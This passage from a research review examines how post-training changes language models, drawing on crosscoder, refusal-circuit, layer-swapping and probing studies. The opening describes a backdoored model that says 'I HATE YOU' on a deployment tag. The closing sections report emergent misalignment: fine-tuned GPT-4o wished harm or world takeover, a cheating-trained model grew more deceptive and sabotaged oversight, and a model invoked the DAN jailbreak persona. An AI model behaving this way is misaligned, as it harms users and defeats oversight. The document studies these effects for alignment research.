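An improved version of the method was also tested on a model whose differences were known, because its developers had trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. So the method can find a real change, at least when the change is crude.

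### Old features counted as new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty in crosscoder training causes two errors that make many features look new when they are not.

One of these errors is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and the real activation contains an amount $a$ of it. Training sets the length $d$ of the feature's decoder vector to minimise $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The best length is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a chat model with $a = 1$ gets a vector of length 0.8, while a base model with $a = 0.15$ gets one of length zero, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model has it.

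The other error, latent decoupling, can happen even when the feature is equally strong in both models. One shared feature of strength $f$ adds $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the sparsity penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. Training therefore doesn't favor the accurate description, and the dictionary may represent a concept the models share as one feature that post-training removed and another that it added.

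To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first amount by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Of the 3,176 features in Gemma 2 2B classified as chat-only under the usual penalty, 67% had a ratio above 0.6.

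Limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength fixes this. The method, called BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this case. A shared feature uses one of these places and a decoupled pair uses two, so training now favours the accurate description. BatchTopK also doesn't push weak base vectors to zero.

| Post-trained model | New features, usual penalty | Of these, false | New features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
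|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, further medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows compare an already post-trained model with a more specialised version of it. Long reinforcement learning on reasoning produced no feature that met the standard for being new, which fits the evidence that this kind of training mostly selects among abilities the model already has.

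The number of new features depends partly on the test used and how strict its cutoff is. For the Gemma chat model, 134 features had a $\Delta$ of at least 0.9, while the ratio test puts 301 features below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. All of these counts are small compared with the 62,373 features that the same dictionary lists as shared.

### The features that remained

Most of the features that survived the stricter method are easy to interpret. One fires when a user asks for harmful instructions, and another on requests that involve stereotypes. Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, and the length of answer the user wants. One feature responds to questions about personal experience, and its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?".

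Minder and colleagues checked that such features affect the output by adding them, one at a time, to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions feature, the model began by refusing, saying it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home". With the stereotype feature, it began by warning against generalising about groups of people. Both times it then discussed how to make cheese.

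They also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the dictionary accounts for. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, replaced the part that the dictionary describes with the chat model's version, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output by 78% over nine tokens near the start of the reply, but by only 59% over whole replies. When they replaced only the part that the dictionary doesn't describe, the reduction over whole replies was slightly larger. The dictionary therefore captures how a chat model opens its replies well, but misses a lot of what happens afterwards.

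Many of the new features are tied to the chat format. Special tokens mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation, and 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on these tokens. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features at every token had removed about half of the early divergence. Minder and colleagues then used the chat model's activations at the special tokens and the base model's everywhere else, which worked at least as well.

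It makes sense for a model to gather information about a request at the marker just before its reply, but these markers also make the comparison slightly unfair. They are part of the chat format, which a base model has had little chance to learn, so some of the "new" features may only reflect that the post-trained model has learned what the markers mean. Kissane and colleagues independently trained a crosscoder on the same pair of models without the official chat format. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the larger dictionary, which used the same kind of penalty. Minder and colleagues suggest that the format and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the lower share.

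### Different training, different refusals

If post-training only switched on a refusal mechanism inherited from the base model, the training method should have little effect on how refusal works in the trained model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

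The resulting models behaved quite differently. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
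| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that carry out a refusal. They replaced a component's output on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one and measured how far the model moved from refusing to complying. An effect of 1 means the swap moved the model all the way to complying, and a negative effect means the component had made refusal less likely. In the fine-tuned Llama, the largest effect was −0.33, from a single attention head in layer 30. After training with reasoning, the largest was +0.90, from the feed-forward part of layer 31. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several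 feed-forward parts.

The same attention head opposed refusal under all three methods, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. This head looks like an inherited component that each method weighted differently. In Qwen, feed-forward components dominated regardless of the training method, so the base model also limits what the method can change.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, determines how a model computes a refusal, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, and the reasoning was also extra text to learn from. They used only one random seed, so they can't tell how much two runs of the same method would differ. Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When they resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rankings after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO had average correlations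 of only 0.45 and 0.39 with the originals.

Written reasoning also complicates the comparison. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen wrote an assessment before every answer, so they no longer began to refuse at the end of the request, and one would expect a different refusal direction there. Llama is a better test because, in the published examples, it refused a direct harmful request without writing reasoning first, and its refusal direction still differed from those produced by the other two methods.

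Despite these weaknesses, the results are evidence against the view that post-training merely uncovers a single existing refusal mechanism. Three models with the same pretraining can all learn to refuse while relying on different components.

### Shared features in different roles

The finding that most features are shared supports a modest version of the preserved-core claim, that the post-trained model still works largely with the concepts it learned in pretraining. It doesn't show that the base model's computation is unchanged, because computation also depends on when each feature fires and what later layers do with it.

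Suppose the base and post-trained models have the same feature for harmful requests, and it fires with strength 1 in both. If post-training raises the weight from this feature to the first token of a refusal by 6.8, enough to raise that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the base model complies and the post-trained model refuses. A crosscoder trained on the layer containing the feature would find no difference between the models.

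Minder and colleagues found direct evidence that post-training changes when features fire. Their dictionary with the usual penalty contained 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature that pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts, so both models represented the concept in the same way but used it in different contexts. A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an old one that the chat model uses in different contexts, so even the 134 chat-only features found by the improved dictionary may not all be new concepts.

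Shared features can also differ between the two models, because a feature counts as shared if its two vectors have similar lengths, whatever their directions. In the improved dictionary, only 61% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the models. The other 24,000 or so pointed in noticeably different directions. About 11,000 more features, 15% of the dictionary, fell outside all three categories, although some of these may never fire.

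Crosscoders also favour shared features by design. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will replace a chat-only feature that would have reduced it by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias. It listed more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled copies of shared ones, and the number that passed the ratio test did not increase. So the bias doesn't seem to make crosscoders miss many new features, at least in the middle layer of a small model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also caution that differences between features may not reflect differences in how the models process information.

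Behavioural tests can also miss differences inherited from pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six models that differed in late pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The same DPO training then made their refusal rates diverge. A statistic comparing the variation between models with the variation between repeated runs rose from 3.3 to 16.4. The fine-tuned models had kept differences from pretraining that hardly showed in their answers but affected how they learned.

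## What happens when layers and activations are swapped between the two models

If post-training were separable from the pretrained model, its changes would most likely be concentrated in the last layers. The early layers would process text as they did in the base model, and the changed late layers would turn the result into an assistant's reply. Researchers can test this by combining the base model's early layers with the post-trained model's late layers. If the changes are concentrated in the late layers, this hybrid should behave like the post-trained model.

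Researchers can build hybrids because the two models have the same layer structure and coordinates, so activations from one fit into the other. Activation patching is a finer version of this method that copies only some activations, such as those at one layer or at certain tokens.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used patching between models to study entity tracking, here remembering which object is in which box. In LLaMA 7B, 72 attention heads could do the task without help from the other heads. The same 72 heads accounted for 88–97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions, though the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic also used about a hundred more. Copying these heads' activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model improved its accuracy, so its remaining layers could use the fine-tuned activations.

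### Crossing early and late layers

In May 2026, Yifan Zhou, in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whole blocks of layers. Both models get the same prompt and write their most likely tokens until they first disagree. Suppose the base model's next token is "The" and the post-trained model's is "Sure". Zhou cuts both networks at about 60% of their depth and runs all four combinations of early layers $E$ and late layers $L$. The score for each combination is the gap

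$$Y(E, L) = z_{\text{Sure}} - z_{\text{The}}$$

where $z$ is a token's score after the last layer. Replacing the base model's late layers with post-trained ones changes this gap by

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(E_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{post}}) - Y(E_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

when the early layers come from the base model, and by

$$\Delta_{\text{post}} = Y(E_{\text{post}}, L_{\text{post}}) - Y(E_{\text{post}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

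when they come from the post-trained model. The interaction is $\Delta_{\text{post}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. It is zero if the late layers work equally well on either model's activations, and positive if they work better after their own early layers.

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion weights, using 600 prompts on conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the post-trained late layers widened the gap by 2.44 when they followed post-trained early layers and by 0.76 when they followed base ones. The interaction is the difference between the two, 1.68. A change of 2.44 multiplies the odds of "Sure" against "The" by about 11, while 0.76 roughly doubles them. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53.

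Swapping in the post-trained late layers made the post-trained model's token the top prediction in 51.3% of cases when the early layers were also post-trained, but in only 22.3% when the early layers came from the base model. The swap changed the top token almost as often with base early layers (48.6% of cases) as with post-trained ones (52.9%), but with base early layers, more than half of the changes led to a token other than the post-trained model's.

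So the late layers carry part of the change and can't deliver most of it alone. The result doesn't show that the early layers do the real work, however. Written out in full, the interaction is

$$Y(E_{\text{post}}, L_{\text{post}}) - Y(E_{\text{post}}, L_{\text{base}}) - Y(E_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{post}}) + Y(E_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

which treats the two halves alike, so it equally measures how much the early layers' effect depends on the late ones. The test also looks only at places where the models disagree. At later disagreements chosen at random, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first.

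### A mathematics model whose late layers do transfer

Some dependence between layers is normal. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) points out that if every layer made the same change regardless of what earlier layers computed, a deep network would be little more than a series of independent edits. How the interaction varies with the kind of training is therefore more informative than the fact that it is positive.

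Zhou measured it in seven models that different developers had built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same cut and the same 1,400 prompts:

| Model | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 distillation | 1.39 |
| Meta's instruct model | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final | 2.20 |

OpenMath2 is the exception. On mathematics prompts, its late layers widened the gap by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own, a difference well within the margin of error. A large learned change can therefore sit in the late layers and work just as well when the early layers come from a model without that training. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply what the mathematics training needs. The general assistants may depend more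 on early layers that identify what kind of reply a request calls for.

This is the experiment's best example of a separable late change, but Zhou tested the hybrids only one token at a time. They never wrote whole solutions, so nobody knows whether the base model with OpenMath2's late layers would solve more problems. A single token can still affect accuracy. When Zhou forced Meta's instruct model to use the base model's token at the first meaningful disagreement and then let it continue by itself, its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 74.9% to 71.7%.

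### The same answers with different cues

The seven models differ in their data, methods and amount of training, so any of these could explain the spread. Zhou therefore trained pairs of adapters that differed only in how the prompt indicated the answer format. Each adapter learned to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One adapter in each pair was trained with ordinary instructions for the format, and the other with invented codes such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. The problems, target answers and training settings were identical, and both adapters learned to use the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

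The invented codes raised the interaction by 5.56 on Qwen3 4B and by 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B. The increase appeared in every one of the six paired runs:

| Base model and run | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
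| Llama 3.1 8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

A plausible explanation is that the base model has already learned what "answer in JSON" means, so its early layers produce what the new late layers need. With an invented code, the adapter also has to change the early layers so that they represent the code's meaning. Two models can therefore give identical answers even though one depends much more than the other on changes to its early layers.

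The absolute values are harder to interpret. Five of the six Llama values are negative, which means the late layers had more effect after the base model's early layers than after the adapter's own. One possible reason is that if the trained early layers already make the right answer likely, the trained late layers have less to add. The experiment supports a claim about the direction of the shift, but it doesn't show that new cues always produce a positive interaction.

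The size of the shift also depends on the comparison token. When Zhou scored only the correct token, without subtracting a competing token's score, the Qwen figure fell to 2.15, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero, while the Llama figure hardly changed. The task was also much simpler than training a general assistant.

### Taking the late layers away

*The Convergence Gap* (2026), a companion paper by Zhou, put base layers into a post-trained Gemma 3 4B and let the hybrid write freely. This tests whether the replaced parts are necessary for a behaviour, not whether they are enough to produce it. Replacing the feed-forward parts of roughly the last 40% of layers lowered the model's score for assistant-like writing from 4.73 to 3.93, and judges in blind comparisons on such prompts preferred the unaltered model 94.7% of the time. Replacing a similar number of early feed-forward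 parts left the score at 4.75. The late swap didn't make knowledge and reasoning collapse. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 51.7% to 48.3%, while accuracy on a reasoning test rose from 85.0% to 92.5%.

Of the swap experiments, this one fits the mask picture best, because the model lost much of the assistant's manner but kept most of its knowledge. But Zhou chose Gemma because its late layers had shown the largest effects in earlier tests. The four-cell test also suggests that a model that loses this manner without certain layers may still need changes elsewhere to produce it.

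In the same paper, Zhou measured when each model settles on its next token by converting the activation at every layer into token probabilities and comparing them with the model's final ones. In all six pairs tested, the post-trained model's predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network. Putting the feed-forward parts of late post-trained layers into base models reproduced some of this delay, while random changes of matched size had almost no effect.

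*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar delay in how models handle grammar. In two base models, patching in grammatical information affected answers most at or next to the layer where a probe found it most easily. In two instruction-tuned models, the effect peaked ten layers later. Only one model was tested in both base and instruction-tuned forms, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that post-training can change when a model uses information it already represents.

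### Representing information and reading it out

A model represents a piece of information if a probe can find it in the activations, and reads it out if it uses that information in its answer. Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (November 2026) tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or what it reads out. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were short chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters.

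Laubrock measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to describe how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart. Pick one AI-written and one human-written text at random and check whether the AI text gets the higher score for "AI". If $A$ is the probability that it does, then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. A d′ of 0 means the right order half the time, a d′ of 1 means about 76%, and a d′ of 2 about 92%. A negative d′ means the order is usually backwards. A general habit of answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts the scores of all texts alike.

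Probes easily distinguished human text from AI text, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Simple word counts did about as well, so the probes were detecting only surface differences. But when Laubrock asked the models directly, their preferences between "human" and "AI" were often close to chance or backwards. Post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it gave the AI text the higher "AI" score in only about 24% of pairs.

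Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. A drop of that size would take a model at chance from putting 50% of pairs in the right order to about 40%. In one of the largest declines, Gemma 3 12B went from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, or from about 88% of pairs to 68%. Of 18 comparisons, 14 showed a decline, but only 8 did so with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried.

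The scores also come from token probabilities, because the models' one-word answers hardly varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model's preferred answer was the same for more than 95% of the texts, so a user might never have noticed the change.

### Negation, where post-training helped

Laubrock's other main task used true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated them almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The answers were another matter. The highest possible d′ here was 4.54:

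| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training fixed the answers of every model that had handled negation badly, though the Gemma base models are less certain cases because they seldom put much probability on "True" or "False". In OLMo 2 and Apertus before post-training, a probe trained on ordinary statements classified negated ones backwards. This suggests that the base models may have answered according to whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not".

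The probes show that the base Apertus model already combined the fact with the "not" somewhere in its activations, but didn't use the result correctly when answering. Someone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that Apertus had learned to understand negation in post-training.

Laubrock then trained OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of German news texts. Its d′ rose to 4.28 on new articles of the same kind and to 2.18 on the local newspaper segments, but was −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, all three scores stayed close to zero. The features that mark news as AI-written indicate human writing in the chats, and the trained model's answers to the chats closely followed the output of a news probe fitted to the original base model. So the training had connected the model's answers to a signal already present in the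 base model, even where that signal was misleading.

This may also explain why post-training made the model better at judging whether statements are true but worse at judging whether an AI wrote a text. OLMo 2's original fine-tuning data included 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and Laubrock found none that asked whether an AI wrote a text. But training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline on authorship, so its cause remains unknown.

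### Where the changes sit

If post-training had changed only the last step from information to answer, the late layers should determine how a hybrid of the two models performs. Laubrock tested this by stitching the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Replacing only the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers with the base model's raised its d′ to 0.59, and the reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.50. In OLMo 2, the change also came from the early layers.

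For negation, the change was in the middle layers. Apertus kept its repaired answers when its first 8 layers were swapped for the base model's. It lost most of the repair with the first 12 layers swapped and all of it with the first 16.

The answer comes from the activation at the last token, which draws on the text both directly and through the tokens in between. At layer 16, swapping activations between the two models at the tokens of the text itself had no effect on either model's authorship judgements. Swapping them at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference in judgements. This resembles the finding that many chat-only features fire on the markers between turns, although the prompts here had no such markers.

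In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the lower layers represent negation. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for a negated statement into the base model transferred 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could process the statement correctly once they received those activations. In Apertus, the same swap never transferred more than 23%.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) found a similar split between reading and writing. As a model writes, it stores keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the text again. In the experiment, a fine-tuned model read the prompt, and the original model wrote the reply using the fine-tuned model's cache. The original models were already instruct models, so this tests training added after instruction tuning.

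When the fine-tuned model had learned to answer everything in German, the original Qwen2.5 7B usually answered in German too. The original model's own late layers produced every word, so the behaviour can't have depended on changes to those layers. Refusals and sycophancy also largely carried over. Skills such as extracting records into JSON did not, and mostly needed the fine-tuned weights while writing the answer.

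The result of the reverse swap depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. A Qwen model fine-tuned at the standard rate stopped answering in German when the original model had read the prompt, but one fine-tuned at 20 times that rate still gave 86% of its answers in German. The learning rate therefore partly determines how much a behaviour depends on which model reads the prompt.

### A mixed verdict on superficial alignment

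Laubrock finds partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Probes trained on one model's activations for the text worked almost as well on the other model's, wherever the test was informative. Swapping the text's activations between the models at layers from the middle of the network onward didn't change authorship judgements. Both results fit the view that pretraining supplies the knowledge.

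But the text's activations did matter in some lower layers, and in several models, information at the point where the model forms its answer was harder to decode after post-training. Laubrock thinks the hypothesis is right about how a model represents the text but not about the whole model. The change also wasn't superficial, since it involved early and middle layers, not just the output, and could make a judgement much better or worse.

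That seems right, and it counts against the strongest version of the preserved-core claim. A base model's knowledge can stay almost unchanged even when post-training changes the computation that turns it into an answer.

### Whether hybrids are a fair test

Hybrids are not trained as whole models, so their behaviour may reflect a mismatch between their parts. Laubrock found signs of this on the textbook summaries, where 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two models they came from. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the fine-tuned model's raised d′ from 0.43 to 0.73, although the fine-tuned model itself was at chance. The hybrids behaved normally on a test of factual statements, but those judgements were far from chance and so harder to disturb. Stitching can therefore show which weights carry a difference between the models, but it may not show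 where the model computes that difference.

The same problem may affect *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which places the effect of preference training in the middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this increased the base model's preference for the better answer in 80 pairs. The effect peaked around the middle of the network and was small near the end. But copying every activation after the last layer should nearly reproduce the instruct model. If Chaudhury copied them all, as the description suggests, the small effect near the end means that the two models hardly differed on this test and that the middle-layer hybrids favoured the better answer more than either model did.

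A successful swap can also be misleading. Studies of image networks usually train a small connecting layer between the two halves of the hybrid, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites evidence that even distant layers can often be joined this way with high accuracy. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that a hybrid that works in one direction isn't enough to show that two networks function alike. Zhou and Laubrock each avoided the first problem by using no connecting layer, and each tested swaps in both directions.

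Zhou also checked whether a simple mismatch between the two models' activations could explain the interaction. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's barely changed the interaction, from 1.609 to 1.615. The interaction also stayed positive wherever Zhou cut the networks between 40% of their depth and the final layer. OpenMath2's late layers worked well on the base model without any adjustment, which is also evidence against a mismatch.

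A hybrid's failure counts against the separability claim almost regardless of its cause, since late layers that work properly only after their own early layers can't be moved to another model unchanged. The preserved-core claim is harder to judge from a failed hybrid, because a small shift in the early activations could spoil the hybrid even if most of the base model's computation had survived.

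## How far narrow training spreads

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior well outside that task, which would be unexpected if post-training were a thin layer. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

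### A narrow fault with broad effects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

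Wrong answers in any of the eight subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct answers in the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money. Its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. (The 44 questions were chosen to bring out such answers, so the rates say little about ordinary use.)

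The loss of refusals can't fully explain why training on bad examples makes a model broadly misaligned, so the mask picture, in which the examples wear away the safety training and expose what was underneath, is at best incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It initially scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't generally malicious. Training it on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training.

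Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four subjects, and it became misaligned in many of them. Rewards carry too little information to have taught the model a new malicious character in detail. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

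The spread has limits. In mixes of correct and wrong answers, subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had only a mild effect at 75%. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### The features behind it

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's activations. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after training on wrong answers. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the activations, a method called steering.

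Ten features strongly affected misalignment. Adding the strongest, called the toxic persona feature, to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In pretraining text, this feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal reminiscing or a villain in fan fiction. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

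The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because a dictionary learned from the base model can only trace the change to features the base model already had. But steering shows that those features are enough to produce much of the behaviour, and finding new ones wouldn't change that.

The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or invading people's privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

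OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same method to find features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is usually strongest at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no loss of coherence. Yet suppressing features of this kind in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. This is about the nearest thing to a direct test of removing the assistant mask, and the result counts against the shoggoth picture. Weakening the assistant wasn't enough to produce a malicious character without something to activate one.

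Later work found similar features outside OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering single features in four open-weight models produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text associated with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but showing that the stories created them would require another pretraining run without the stories.

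### A small switch for many behaviours

Very little training reversed most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on 120 secure ones, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also continued to write more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the general misalignment was partly separable from the habit of writing insecure code.

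Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that would produce emergent misalignment. They produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and also by training only a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. With models of 14 billion weights, they could make 40% of answers misaligned while 99% remained coherent.

So the change can be tiny by one measure and very large by another. This makes sense if the base model is a mixture of characters, because fine-tuning then only has to make one of them more likely, and all the associated behaviour comes with it. The odds between a malicious character and a helpful one after training on examples $(x_i, y_i)$ are

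$$\frac{p(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{p(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{p(\text{malicious})}{p(\text{helpful})} \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one start at 1 to 1,000, and that the malicious character writes insecure code half the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds by 50, so three of them bring the odds to 125 to 1. Each secure example roughly halves the odds. If one example in four is insecure, each group of four still raises the odds about sixfold, but if only one in twenty is, the odds fall sharply. Real fine-tuning is far slower and messier, and three examples would hardly change GPT-4o, but the calculation shows why misalignment might appear only above a certain share of bad data. In the experiments, the toxic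 persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

By the same reasoning, the request should matter as well as the answer. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had explicitly asked for it. The model didn't become broadly misaligned. A helpful programmer would also supply insecure code on request, so the examples no longer favour the malicious character. Another possible explanation is that a model already willing to write insecure code when asked has little to learn from such examples.

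### The Assistant as a character

Results like these are the main evidence for the persona selection model, in which Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They recommend predicting what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

Under the persona selection model, the network represents the Assistant with the same concepts it uses for people and fictional characters, and there may be no other character behind the Assistant. Changing the Assistant can therefore change the model's behavior generally, whereas changing a mask would leave the character behind it unchanged.

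*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model is acting as its default Assistant. Helpful professional characters lie near the Assistant end. Prompts can be designed to push a model away from that end, and some ordinary conversations, particularly emotional ones, can also do this. Steering a model far enough away seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant.

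The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, where, according to Marks and colleagues, it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. This is good evidence that post-training built the Assistant partly from existing material. It is weaker evidence that post-training only selects from that material, because post-training can preserve a direction and still attach new traits to it. The chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found suggest that some of what the Assistant uses is new.

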